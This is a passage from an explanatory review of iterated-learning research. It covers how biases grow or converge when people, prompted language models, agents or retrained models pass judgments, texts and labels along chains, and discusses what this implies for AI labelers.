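The chain in this model exaggerates the learners' bias rather than just reproducing it. The experiment therefore tests an exception to the theorem rather than the theorem itself, especially since every participant also saw the dots. It does show that the exception occurs in people. Although the question about dots has a right answer, Hardy and colleagues measured bias as a leaning toward one color, separately from accuracy. That measure would also work for questions without a right answer, which include many questions about a chatbot's behaviour.

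### Changing which votes people see

If the bias grows because people see a biased set of votes, showing them a more balanced set should help. Hardy and colleagues did this by resampling, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. They estimated each participant's leaning from all of that person's answers, then weighted each vote by its probability in a balanced population divided by its probability coming from that person. A vote for blue from someone who nearly always says green gets a high weight. The next generation saw votes drawn according to these weights, so a person might see six of eight votes for green when the actual count was seven.

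The second experiment had 2,464 participants and again ran for eight generations. The third had 960 participants and two generations. In the third, the most biased people's votes were the most likely to be passed on, as can happen on social media.

| Measure | Alone | In a network | In a network with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, chose the rewarded color | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
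| Second experiment, correct | 57.4% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Third experiment, chose the rewarded color | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

Resampling removed about four fifths of the added bias in the second experiment and about three quarters in the third, with no significant loss of accuracy compared with ordinary networks. It did not remove the bias that people had on their own.

A labeling company could try something similar, but only with labelers who lean in different directions. Half of the networks in these experiments earned points for green and half for blue, so the researchers could estimate what a balanced population would say. If all of a company's labelers came from one base model and shared its leaning, comparing them with one another would not reveal it, so the company would need to compare them with people or other model families.

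### Conversations about risk

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how a judgment changes as people pass it on in ordinary conversation. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, a widely used and controversial antibacterial chemical. That person then discussed triclosan with a second person, the second with a third, and so on, in chains of up to ten people.

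Most of the facts disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second conversation and three, all distorted, reached the last. The chains also diverged. On average, 53 percent of what one chain's first speaker said was missing from another's first conversation, and by the tenth conversation this figure had risen to 87 percent. One chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

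Unlike the details, the tone changed in a consistent direction. Speakers dropped reassuring statements faster than warnings, so the proportion of warnings grew along the chain. People who considered triclosan more dangerous did this more, although the correlation was only 0.25 and the researchers measured opinions after the conversations, which may have influenced them. Listeners moved a little under half of the way toward the tone of what they heard. The same chain can therefore show random error in the details and drift toward a bias in the overall verdict. A company that compared only its labelers' explanations might see the chains diverging and miss that their verdicts were converging.

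The study's most dramatic claim, that a message can end up strengthening a group's bias even if it originally supported the opposite view, comes from computer simulations. All 15 real chains began with the same articles, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a different starting message. Much of the amplification also follows from the simulations' assumptions. A simulated speaker who is even slightly worried is more likely to add a warning than to drop one, and more likely to drop a reassurance than to add one, which eventually pushes the message to an extreme.

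The direction of drift may depend on the subject. In *Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'*, Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019) had participants pass stories along chains. Participants passed on morally good content more accurately than neutral or morally bad content, and they passed on emotionally arousing content less accurately. A general preference for bad news would not explain these results.

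### How advice becomes a prohibition

Human chains are most similar to a chain of labelers when people pass on a judgment about what is acceptable. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, invented an island where creatures called Glerks live. Participants in the first generation read, for example, that purple berries are unsafe for Glerks because they are poisonous. They then wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child, and rated statements such as "It is forbidden for Glerks to eat purple berries" from 1 to 6. Each person in the next generation read one of these messages, chosen at random, and did the same. The researchers ran five such scenarios for four generations each, recruiting 90 people per generation for each scenario.

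The original text contained no rule, and people who read it rated "forbidden" 3.48 on average, just below the midpoint of the scale. By the fourth generation the average was 4.32. Agreement that Glerks are punished for the action rose from 3.21 to 3.82. Over the generations, messages with a reason became less common, and bare instructions like "Don't eat the purple berries" became more common.

Readers tended to treat an instruction as a rule when it came without a reason. In a second study, where the original text said only that Glerks find the berries icky, people who received an instruction alone rated eating the berries 1.25 points more forbidden than people who also received a reason. Because the messages were assigned at random, the missing reason probably caused much of the difference. Later generations also came to believe that the berries were unsafe, though the original text never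 mentioned any danger. Average agreement that they were unsafe rose from 2.68 in the first generation to 4.62 in the fourth.

A rule can also spread to cases it was not meant for. In another study, the berries were unsafe only for a different group, the Hibbles. The share of Glerk parents' messages that simply told the child not to eat the berries rose from 9 percent in the first generation to 44 percent in the fourth.

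Partington and colleagues also started chains from an outright ban. It mostly survived, with an average rating of 4.93 for "forbidden" in the fourth generation. The rating was falling by about 0.2 points per generation, while in the chains that began with advice it was rising at about the same rate. The ratings may have been converging on the same value, but they still differed after four generations.

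The learners in these chains misjudge how their data arose, because they treat what may have been a teacher's advice as a rule. The proof assumes that learners don't make this kind of mistake, so it doesn't guarantee that these chains end at the learners' prior. Labels could lead to the same mistake, since they usually come without reasons. Suppose a labeler following the lenient rule on painkillers marks an answer "unacceptable" because it gives the wrong dose. A successor that sees only the label could conclude that answers should not name doses at all. This is an analogy, and a company could test it by having its labelers pass on their reasons with their labels.

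### Direction, speed and the starting data

The experiments differ in what they can show about convergence, because only some researchers knew the learners' bias in advance or started chains from several different points.

| What people passed on | How researchers knew the bias | Starting points | Generations or rounds | Did the start still matter at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of bars | Earlier studies | Four | 9 | Possibly |
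| Amoebae, two examples | Earlier studies and people's choices | Six | 10 | No |
| Amoebae, three examples | Earlier studies and people's choices | Six | 10 | Yes |
| Fish widths, each person's own chains | Training | Three | 40 | Not a fair test |
| Votes about dots | Payment | One | 8 | Not tested |
| Talk about triclosan | A related questionnaire | One | Up to 10 | Not tested |
| Advice about berries | Inferred from the results | Several | 4 | Yes |

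The evidence is strongest on the direction in which chains move. Wherever researchers knew the bias in advance or set it themselves, the chains moved toward it. The experiments with fish and dots are especially convincing because the researchers chose the bias, so the groups did not otherwise differ systematically.

The chains often converged quickly, but their speed is a poor guide to how quickly AI labelers would converge. The quickest chains passed on very little information, such as two amoebae or a half-second glimpse of a fish. A model that trains on thousands of relevant labels has much more evidence, and the amoeba chains converged much more slowly with just one more example. The human speeds are a better guide for topics that come up only once or twice in a batch.

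No experiment has shown that a chain of people ends at a prior that researchers had fully measured beforehand. Navarro and colleagues' simulated election chains did not match the answers of people who received no advice, and Perfors and Navarro's experiment with squares showed that the end point can also depend on what people are asked to describe. Each new participant in a human chain arrives with their ordinary beliefs intact, like a successor model trained afresh from the same base. Human chains therefore provide almost no evidence about the other way to train successors, in which each labeler inherits its predecessor's weights.

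### Are memory limits and task demands to blame?

People might produce these results because they forget, or because the task steers them toward certain answers, rather than because of a prior. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* raises this possibility for the rising and falling lines. Rising lines might take over because people store them more accurately, or because people who remember nothing tend to guess a rising line.

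The theory predicts the second possibility, since a guess made without any memory shows the person's prior. Kalish and colleagues also point out that a prior can include limits on how people process information. Xu and Griffiths treat memory in the same way. In their model, someone with a blurred memory of a fish does best by combining it with what they know about fish in general. The more blurred the memory, the faster the chain converges, but the average it converges to stays the same.

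The first possibility is a more serious problem. Suppose people find two rules equally plausible but forget one 5 percent of the time and the other 20 percent of the time, and anyone who forgets guesses between the two at random. The chain will spend 80 percent of its time on the more memorable rule. The theorem would give an even split if learners allowed for the difference in memorability, but people may not. A researcher who used the end of this chain to estimate the prior would wrongly conclude that people find the more memorable rule more plausible.

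The amoeba chains show that convergence doesn't require forgetting, because the examples and all the possible answers stayed on the screen together. They also show that memory affects where a chain ends. In the 1961 study, the hardest type of species to learn was one in which any two members share exactly one feature. In the chains, people chose each species of this type more often than each species of three types that had been easier to learn in that study. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the hardest type's symmetry is easier to notice when people don't have to memorize the examples.

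Task demands are harder to rule out. For example, asking participants to speak as a parent may encourage them to give commands. Partington and colleagues checked this by having participants address a newcomer to the island instead of a child. Ratings of the action as forbidden and punished still rose, but the fall in ratings of it as permitted was no longer significant.

The theory can account for all of these influences by including them in the prior. But if the prior means whatever determines people's answers in a given task, a chain that converges to it provides evidence about that task, and the result may change when the task does. The claim that chains converge to the prior also becomes hard to refute unless someone measures the prior separately. Measuring it is easier for a language model than for a person. A company could have its base model label answers before any training on the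 topic, repeat the question in several wordings to see how much the task itself matters, and compare the results with the labels at the end of the chain.

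## Experiments that pass outputs between language models through prompts

To run a chain of language models, a program puts some data into a prompt, gets the model's answer, and builds the next prompt from that answer. Each call starts afresh, so the model receives the previous call's output but nothing earlier. The model learns from the data in its prompt, through in-context learning, without any change to its weights. All the learners in the chain share one prior because they are the same model given the same instructions. If they also meet the theorem's other conditions, the chain's final answers reflect that prior.

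### GPT-4's expectations about lifespans, coins and the future

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 how long a man of a given age would live. If it answered 80, their program picked a random age between 1 and 80 and asked about a man of that age. This random choice reflects the assumption that we are equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life. If GPT-4 makes the same assumption and samples its guesses from its posterior, the guesses should converge to its prior over lifespans.

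Each task had 100 chains of 12 rounds. The temperature was set to 1, so that GPT-4's answers were sampled according to the probabilities it assigned them.

| What GPT-4 estimated | What the prompt gave it | Starting points | Rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of two causes | Gene activity in 32 DNA fragments | Four | 7 or 8 |
| Share of heads | Ten coin flips | Three | 1 |
| Six everyday quantities, such as lifespans and baking times | The amount so far | One each | 2 to 11 |
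| Dates of three future events | The date of an earlier milestone | One each | 5 to 9 |

In the task about causes, half of the DNA fragments had been near a protein, and GPT-4 judged how strongly the protein and other background causes affected a gene. Twenty-five chains began from each of four combinations of weak and strong causes. A statistical test indicated that the chains had converged by round 7 when the protein could switch the gene on, and by round 8 when it could switch the gene off. Each everyday quantity had only one starting point, such as 150 years for a lifespan, so although the answers stopped changing, those chains can't show whether other starting points would have led to the same answers.

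Psychologists had already run these tasks with people, but their results were available only as published graphs, so Zhu and Griffiths compared most of the distributions by eye. GPT-4's most common guesses matched people's for all six everyday quantities. The clearest difference was in guesses of how long pharaohs reigned, which people overestimate, apparently because they have modern lifespans in mind. GPT-4's guesses were more accurate.

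Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether the recovered prior could predict new answers. They asked GPT-4 more questions about genes, with 8, 16 or 32 fragments in each group, and compared its answers with those of a Bayesian model using either the recovered prior or a flat one. When the protein could switch the gene on, the correlation was 0.86 with the recovered prior and 0.85 with the flat one. When the protein could switch it off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the typical error was slightly larger with the recovered prior. These results support the recovered prior only weakly, partly because any prior has little effect with so many fragments.

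### How a chain can mislead about the prior

The coin chains spread out until most were close to all heads or all tails, as human chains do. Zhu and Griffiths took this U-shaped distribution to be GPT-4's prior. But a model with no preference that repeated whatever proportion it saw could produce a similar shape, because its chains would get stuck once all ten flips agreed. About two thirds of these chains would be stuck by the twelfth round.

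Researchers can distinguish a model that copies from one with a U-shaped prior by checking whether chains that start at 30 percent heads end at all tails more often than chains that start at 70 percent. Cui and Yu later returned to this task to study whether models sample their answers or choose them deterministically.

A chain that reaches the same result from every starting point may still fail to reveal the model's prior. If a model answered "78" for every man younger than 78, its chain would soon settle on 78 from any start, even though its prior might be spread over many ages.

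The program's assumption about the data can also affect the result. When asking about future events, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 when an earlier milestone, such as human-level AI, would happen and asked when a later one, such as superhuman AI, would follow. Their program then drew a new date for the earlier milestone at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony.

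Suppose, however, that a model always added ten years to the milestone date. In each round, the random draw would halve the average distance from 2024, and the model would then add ten years. The chain would settle at an average of 2044 and a median of about 2043, wherever it began. A median of 2042 could therefore reflect an opinion about the gap between human-level and superhuman AI, combined with the program's way of choosing dates. Repeating the chains with a different rule for choosing the milestone date would show how much the rule affects the result.

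*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gives some later support to the idea that language models update roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. In its experiments, models often started with a biased expectation about a coin but then updated on example flips in a broadly Bayesian way. Most of the remaining error came from the initial expectation. However, a chain reveals that expectation only if the model also samples its answers from its posterior and makes correct assumptions about how its data were generated.

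### A chain checked against its model's training text

An earlier experiment, *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022), had a better standard of comparison. It studied BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles and books and had no chat training. If it learned well, it should assign high probability to sentences like the ones in those sources.

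At each step of the chain, the program hid a randomly chosen word of a sentence and drew a replacement from BERT's probabilities. In one chain, "food was running short" became "time was running short" and then "time was running out". The random choice matters because BERT's predictions for different positions may be inconsistent with each other, so replacing words in a fixed order can give a result that depends on the order.

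Some chains got stuck repeating one sentence, in some cases for 5,000 rounds. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", for example, no single word was likely to change. Yamakoshi and colleagues solved this by giving each chain a one in a thousand chance, at every round, of restarting from a blank sentence. They also ran ten chains from each of 20 Wikipedia sentences, half with a high probability under BERT and half with a low one. The sentence probabilities in the two groups of chains soon began to overlap.

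The researchers then compared 5,000 sentences from the chains with BERT's training text. Word frequency rankings in the two sets of text had a correlation of 0.75, or 0.83 for words that appeared more than ten times. The chains produced slightly too many nouns and too few verbs, and some odd sentences such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters." Another way of sampling sentences from the same model gave a correlation of only 0.48, so an estimate of a model's prior depends on how researchers run the chain as well as on the model.

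The BERT chains come closer than the GPT-4 chains to showing a pretraining prior, because BERT had no later training that could have changed that prior. But BERT is far smaller than current models, and its chains passed on sentences instead of judgments.

### A proof that prompted chains amplify bias

According to Zhu and Griffiths, a chain of language models should reproduce the models' prior, but Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that it should exaggerate the prior. They assume that a model reading examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference about the rule behind them. They also argue that when the examples come from the same model with the same instructions, the model continues them as if it had picked the single most probable rule, which would make it a maximizing learner.

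The second assumption is doubtful for short prompts. A few examples can leave several rules plausible, and a model that weights each rule's predictions by its posterior probability behaves like a sampling learner.

For maximizing learners, Ren and colleagues prove that the chain ends at a stationary point of the prior, such as a local peak. Their proof treats the chain as a version of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical algorithm, but the main idea is short. Suppose each learner sees $m$ examples. Learner $t$ then adopts approximately the rule

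$$h_t=\arg\max_h\left[\frac{1}{m}\log P(h)+\sum_d P(d\mid h_{t-1})\log P(d\mid h)\right]$$

The first term is larger for rules with a higher prior. The second is larger for rules that better fit the examples the previous learner would typically produce, and it is largest for that learner's own rule. A learner will therefore switch only to a rule with a higher prior, so the prior probability of the current rule can't fall from one generation to the next.

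This does not guarantee that the chain reaches the most probable rule. In the painkiller example, the strict rule is four times as probable as the lenient one, an advantage of 1.39 on the logarithmic scale. If the previous labeler was lenient and each label is right 90 percent of the time, an average label favours the lenient rule by 1.76, so one label per generation is enough to keep the chain lenient forever. If each label is right 70 percent of the time, an average label favours the lenient rule by only 0.34, so the chain turns strict with up to four labels per generation but stays lenient with five.

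The formula also replaces the actual examples with their average, which is a good approximation only when there are many examples. When there are few, chance can move the chain in either direction, as it did in the earlier calculations for maximizing learners. But a large batch of examples leaves the prior with little weight. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this slows the process, but it can stop the process entirely when learners choose between two distinct rules. The proof fits judgments of degree better, because each learner can move slightly toward the peak.

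### Testing the proof with rules and acronyms

Ren and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B. Much stronger models have since replaced all four. In one task, a model received examples of which combinations of five objects turned on a light. It proposed a rule, then used that rule to produce new examples for a fresh copy of the model. A rule classified each object as turning the light on, leaving it off or undetermined, so there were 243 possible rules. Over the generations, the model's probabilities became concentrated on a single rule.

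To create a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The instruction was unrelated to the task, but it raised the probability of rules in which the screen left the light off. The researchers tried six strengths of bias. At five of them, the probability of the favoured answer approached 1 when the starting examples gave weak evidence for a different rule. Stronger evidence slowed or prevented this.

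In another version, eight starting examples fitted both a rule with the favoured answer and a rule without it. The table compares chains whose models only imitated their predecessors with chains in which an outside program checked each rule against the starting examples and told the model about any errors.

| Model | Favoured answer, imitation only | Favoured answer and all eight examples right, imitation only | Favoured answer and all eight examples right, with checking |
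|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, older version | 70% | 15% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | 80% | 0% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Three of the four models moved strongly toward the favoured answer, while Mixtral chose it less often than the one-third expected by chance. Without checking, the final rules explained only about five or six of the original eight examples on average, so the chains became less accurate as well as biased. Self-checking was less reliable than outside checking. For Claude 3 Haiku, it reduced the share of fully successful chains from 30 to 15 percent.

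Researchers also used an acronym-inventing task to test a bias they had not created. Language models tend to produce common words, so they should tend to produce acronyms that spell them. Each chain began with 20 acronyms, of which two to ten spelled a common word, and the model then produced 20 more in each generation. In chains that began with four or more common words, over 90 percent of the final acronyms spelled one. In chains that began with two, the figure was 44 percent, so the starting examples still affected the result. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that did not spell a common word, the final share was between 22 and 50 percent. Filtering the outputs passed to the next generation can therefore limit a bias that people already know about.

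### Repeated retelling

Other researchers have passed whole texts along chains of models, as Bartlett did with people, and measured how the texts' qualities change. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) used six models and 20 human-written texts. A model rephrased each text, took inspiration from it or continued it, and the next call did the same with the result, for 50 generations. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were.

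They summarized each set of chains by fitting a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score. If the slope is $s$ and the intercept is $I$, the chains pull texts toward

$$l=\frac{I}{1-s}$$

Perez and colleagues call $l$ the position of an attractor and $1-s$ its strength. For example, if the final positivity is 0.3 plus 0.4 times the initial positivity, the attractor is at 0.5 and its strength is 0.6. This means that a text's positivity moves 60 percent of the way to 0.5 over the 50 generations.

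Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. Open-ended instructions had stronger effects than restrictive ones, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. A single retelling often predicted the outcome poorly. When the models took inspiration from the texts, Mistral 7B's versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one generation, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine. A company that tested only one generation of labelers could likewise choose the model whose judgments drift further.

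The straight line can also hide important patterns. With the Llama models, the texts split into two groups by positivity, and one attractor position can't describe both. Perez and colleagues avoid calling attractors "priors", partly because they think it is unclear whether language models have priors as people do.

A newer model shows similar convergence over longer chains. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on "the important parts" of a text 100 times. Texts that began with different levels of certainty and emotion moved toward the same moderately confident, unemotional style. On average, about nine of the 26 marked details in a news story survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted longer than figures, quotations and expressions of doubt.

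The loss of details differs from the convergence in style because a model can restore a moderate tone at any step but can't recover a vote count that has disappeared from the text. The number of details may therefore level off because the easily lost ones have gone, so the leveling off is weak evidence about a prior. People who read the final texts rated them as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

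Instructions can affect how much a chain changes its material. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) points out that telling models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible" may make them seem more faithful than they would be without that instruction. Its experiment compares this instruction with a plain request to relay the message and a request to relay it as inaccurately as possible. A company that asked labelers to copy their predecessor's standards exactly might see less drift than one that asked only for labels.

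None of these experiments passes moral verdicts or safety labels between models, so their evidence about labelers is indirect. It concerns tone and content more than decisions about what is acceptable.

### Agents that hand over what they have learned

A chain can fail because it loses evidence, even if its learners have no relevant bias. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) introduced 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, a player has to work out how two dials, two buttons and four lamps are related. Invented names kept models from relying on what they had read in pretraining. Models that were told nothing almost always failed, but a 300-character note from the designer let them succeed in most games.

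Liu compared one agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For four of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did after four rounds. For the other two, it did about as well as the single agent did after 2.5 or 3 rounds.

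Liu then changed what each agent could see. The table shows scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where the chain did worst compared with the single agent. Scores are out of 5 and averaged over the last four rounds.

| What carried over from earlier rounds | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the full record | 3.47 |
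| The full record, with no note | 4.29 |
| One agent's memory of all the rounds | 4.24 |

Writing each note from the full record recovered 70 percent of the loss overall, 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 40 percent for a weaker model. Asking for more careful or better organized notes made little difference. A rule that takes several rounds to discover depends on observations that seem unimportant at first, and once a note leaves them out, no later agent can combine them.

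This result supports the claim that a bottleneck loses evidence, but it doesn't measure drift toward a prior. In later notes, only about 5 percent of the facts were wrong, while roughly half were missing or unclear. Liu did not test whether the errors leaned in a consistent direction. The agents also saw new evidence in every round, and their average score was still rising in the eighth. For a labeling company, the practical lesson is to keep the original human labels and the reasons for them, and give both to whoever writes the next set of instructions. Summarizing the previous instructions each time would risk the same loss.

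### Reports that return as new evidence

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a different failure, in which a model counts the same evidence repeatedly. In a typical prompt, the model must judge whether a valve is open, given a starting probability and one person's measurement. Each further report repeats that measurement, states that it adds nothing new, and quotes the model's previous score. The correct probability stays the same however many reports arrive.

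The researchers tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, after training them on the basic task. They measured drift as the average change in log-odds between the original prompt and the prompt with repeated reports. Their own method added training on groups of related prompts. It penalized changes in the answer when the prompts differed only in repeated reports, and it rewarded the correct change when a prompt contained a new measurement.

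| Repeated reports | Qwen3-4B, basic training | Qwen3-4B, new method | Phi-4-mini, basic training | Phi-4-mini, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |

A change of 1.01 would move a probability of 60 percent up to about 80 percent or down to about 35 percent. The figures leave out the direction of change, so they don't show that the models always became more confident.

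Huang and colleagues compared the models' reactions to a copied report and to a new measurement with the same author and result. The difference between Qwen's two reactions was only 3 percent of the correct difference after basic training, but 78 percent with the new method. This suggests that the new method did not simply make the models ignore everything.

The original measurement and all the reports remain visible in these prompts, so they do not form a closed chain like those in the theorem. The failure is closer to the double counting by Navarro's jurors. The new method depends on accurate information about where each report came from. A labeling company could record whether each label came from a person or a model, but it would still have to train its labelers to use that information. Nobody has shown that the method works for safety judgments or for the much larger models that companies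 use.

### What a chat model's prior includes

In Ren and colleagues' theory, the prior consists of a model's expectations given its instructions but no examples. One irrelevant sentence about a screen changed it. For a chat model, the prior also reflects all training after pretraining. If a chain of chat models became stricter about painkiller doses, the cause could be the pretraining text, later safety training or the wording of the prompt.

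To separate the influence of pretraining from that of later training, researchers could run the same chains on a base model and on the chat model made from it. Base models follow instructions poorly, so both models should see a plain list of labeled answers followed by an unlabeled one. Some chains should start with strict labels and others with lenient ones. The researchers should sample each new label from the model's probabilities and repeat the test with several layouts of the list. If the base model's chains all ended near 80 percent strict labels and the chat model's near 95 percent, later training would account for the difference. Someone who tested only the chat model would then overestimate how strongly pretraining favored strictness.

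If the labels at the end of a chain differ from those the same model gives without examples, one of the theorem's conditions has probably failed.

Perez and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B in the same way, using texts. The chat versions' attractors were at texts that were shorter and harder to read. The attractors for toxicity and positivity hardly moved, although chat training seemed to strengthen the pull toward low toxicity. They suggest that developers may already have removed toxic text from the pretraining data. A pretraining prior can therefore reflect a company's choices about training data.

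Even a careful comparison would measure only how models learn from prompts. A model might generalize differently if it were trained on the same labels instead of seeing them in a prompt, and companies build new labelers by training them. For this reason, Guo and colleagues present their retraining experiments as a complement to Ren and colleagues' prompted chains.

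## Experiments that train each model on its predecessor's output

Most experiments that train a chain of models come from research on model collapse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that language models lose diversity and accuracy when they are trained repeatedly on their predecessors' text. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare patterns usually disappear first, while average performance looks stable, and in extreme cases the models end up writing nonsense. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that a chain can avoid collapse if each generation's text is added to the original data instead of replacing it.

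### Why lost variety is weak evidence of a prior

Variety can fall even when learners have no bias. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a fair die that someone rolls ten times and then reweights to match the results. If no 2 comes up, the new die can never roll a 2. Each face has a 16 percent chance of not coming up in ten rolls, so on average about one of the six faces disappears in the first round. After enough rounds, the die always lands on the same face, and chance determines which one.

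In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) ran a chain on logic expressions because a program can check whether they are correct. The outputs stayed correct while their diversity declined. Fresh data slowed the decline but did not stop it.

Drift toward a bias can also happen without random error. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) analyzes a chain in which each learner fits a linear rule to its predecessor's labels. The labels contain no mistakes, but there are too few of them to determine every coefficient. The learner's inductive bias is to choose the rule with the smallest coefficients among those that fit. If each generation labels new inputs, the rule shrinks toward zero whatever its starting values. With half as many examples as coefficients, its expected squared size halves in every generation. If all generations label the same inputs,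 the rule shrinks once and then stays the same. The proof is about a very simple learner, but it suggests that a company would see more drift if it gave each labeler new questions than if it reused one fixed set.

A model's output can also shift in a particular direction before it visibly loses variety. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), researchers repeatedly continued a language model's pretraining on synthetic text. In all four settings, the model came to associate occupations with gender more strongly before the usual signs of collapse appeared.

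### Ten generations from the same base model

The experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closest to the theory because it keeps the starting model fixed. They used Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B and ran each condition five times. Each model wrote its successor's training text by continuing short prompts.

Their main measure is high when sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammar. Human text scores 0.43, and the table shows the scores for Llama-2. The "very regular" text came from an artificial grammar with no irregular forms.

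| Starting text and filter | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Very regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, random 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, best 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Guo and colleagues regard the rise followed by a fall as the strongest evidence for iterated learning, since ordinary model collapse would produce only a fall. They started some chains from very regular text to check that the rise wasn't just the model cleaning up messy data. But the rise in those chains was only 0.02, while the five runs that started from ordinary text ranged from 0.29 to 0.33 by generation 10.

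Irregular English verb forms declined by 43 percent. Rare ones such as "wrung" had become regular ("wringed") by the third generation, while "went" mostly lasted until the tenth. The five runs also became more alike, as a measure of the difference between them fell from 0.042 to 0.019. Random error alone would have made them diverge, so something else was moving them in a common direction.

The pretraining prior could explain the result, but so could the way the models' text was sampled. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely words, and excluded the least likely words at each step. Both settings remove rare forms in every generation, and in the same way in every run. Temperature also affected the score, which by generation 10 was 0.24 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.37 at a temperature of 1.

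### Had the chains converged?

Guo and colleagues interpret the similar scores of 0.31 and 0.33 as consistent with convergence to a prior. The gap between the chains from the two starting texts shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, which is good evidence that the starting text was losing its influence. But both chains started well above their final scores and were falling, so they might not have settled at those values. Starting a chain below 0.31 and seeing whether it rose would be a stronger test.

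The scores were also still changing. With ordinary text, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.31 over the last three generations. If the decline slowed at the rate Guo and colleagues estimate, the score would fall to roughly 0.21. They give two estimates of when the chain would settle, about 17 generations and 25 to 30, so ten generations are too few by either estimate.

They also did not measure the prior separately, for example by scoring passages that the base model wrote before any training. This check matters more because the published procedure has the untrained base model write the first generation's passages. If this is literally true, the starting text could influence the chain only through the prompts, and the first generation's score of 0.43 was the base model's own, so the chain would have moved away from the prior. The rest of the description suggests that the base model trained on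 the starting text first, in which case its score before training is unknown.

When Guo and colleagues passed on 5,000 passages instead of 50,000, the score peaked earlier and the chain settled by about generation 15. The theory predicts faster convergence with less data, but random loss is also faster with smaller samples, so the result fits both explanations. Guo and colleagues call the match with the theory a structural correspondence, not a formal equivalence. They say it is still unknown when this kind of training approximates sampling from a posterior.

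The filters had a clearer effect. A larger Llama model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Keeping the best 70 percent held the score at 0.48, and an evaluator from a different model family gave nearly the same result. Keeping a random 70 percent made no significant difference, so the benefit came from selecting passages by score. Such a filter brings outside evidence into every generation, but it protects only the qualities that the evaluator can recognize.

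The choice of filter can also determine how much variety survives. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proves that selecting data by several preferences can keep a stable mixture in the chain. In its experiments, variety fell quickly when one aim, such as harmlessness, dominated the selection.

### Starting points on both sides

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) started chains from five mixtures of left-wing and right-wing tweets by US senators, ranging from all left-wing to all right-wing. The chains ran for 20 generations. In each generation, they trained a fresh base model, chosen at random from four small ones, on a growing pool of human-written and model-written posts.

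Text from the extreme starting points became more moderate, as neutral tweets replaced extreme ones. Chains that started moderately left-wing moved further left, and chains that started moderately right-wing ended up leaning left. These shifts would all occur if the models pulled every chain toward a point somewhat left of neutral. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the tweets, so the location of that point also depends on how that model scores them.

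The final lean still depended on where the chain started. This doesn't contradict the theory, because new human posts entered the pool in every generation. The four base models may also have different priors, in which case the chain had no single prior to converge to. On another set of tweets, chains hardly changed when one sixteenth of the new posts came from models. The changes grew as this share rose to about half, then leveled off.

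Kovač and colleagues also trained models on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia text together and looked for features of the human text that predicted later losses of quality and variety. Of 21 significant relationships, only three linked a feature of one site's text to losses in another's. If the same holds for topics, a company's labels on common subjects may do little to keep its labels on painkillers stable.

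### AI reviewers trained on AI reviews

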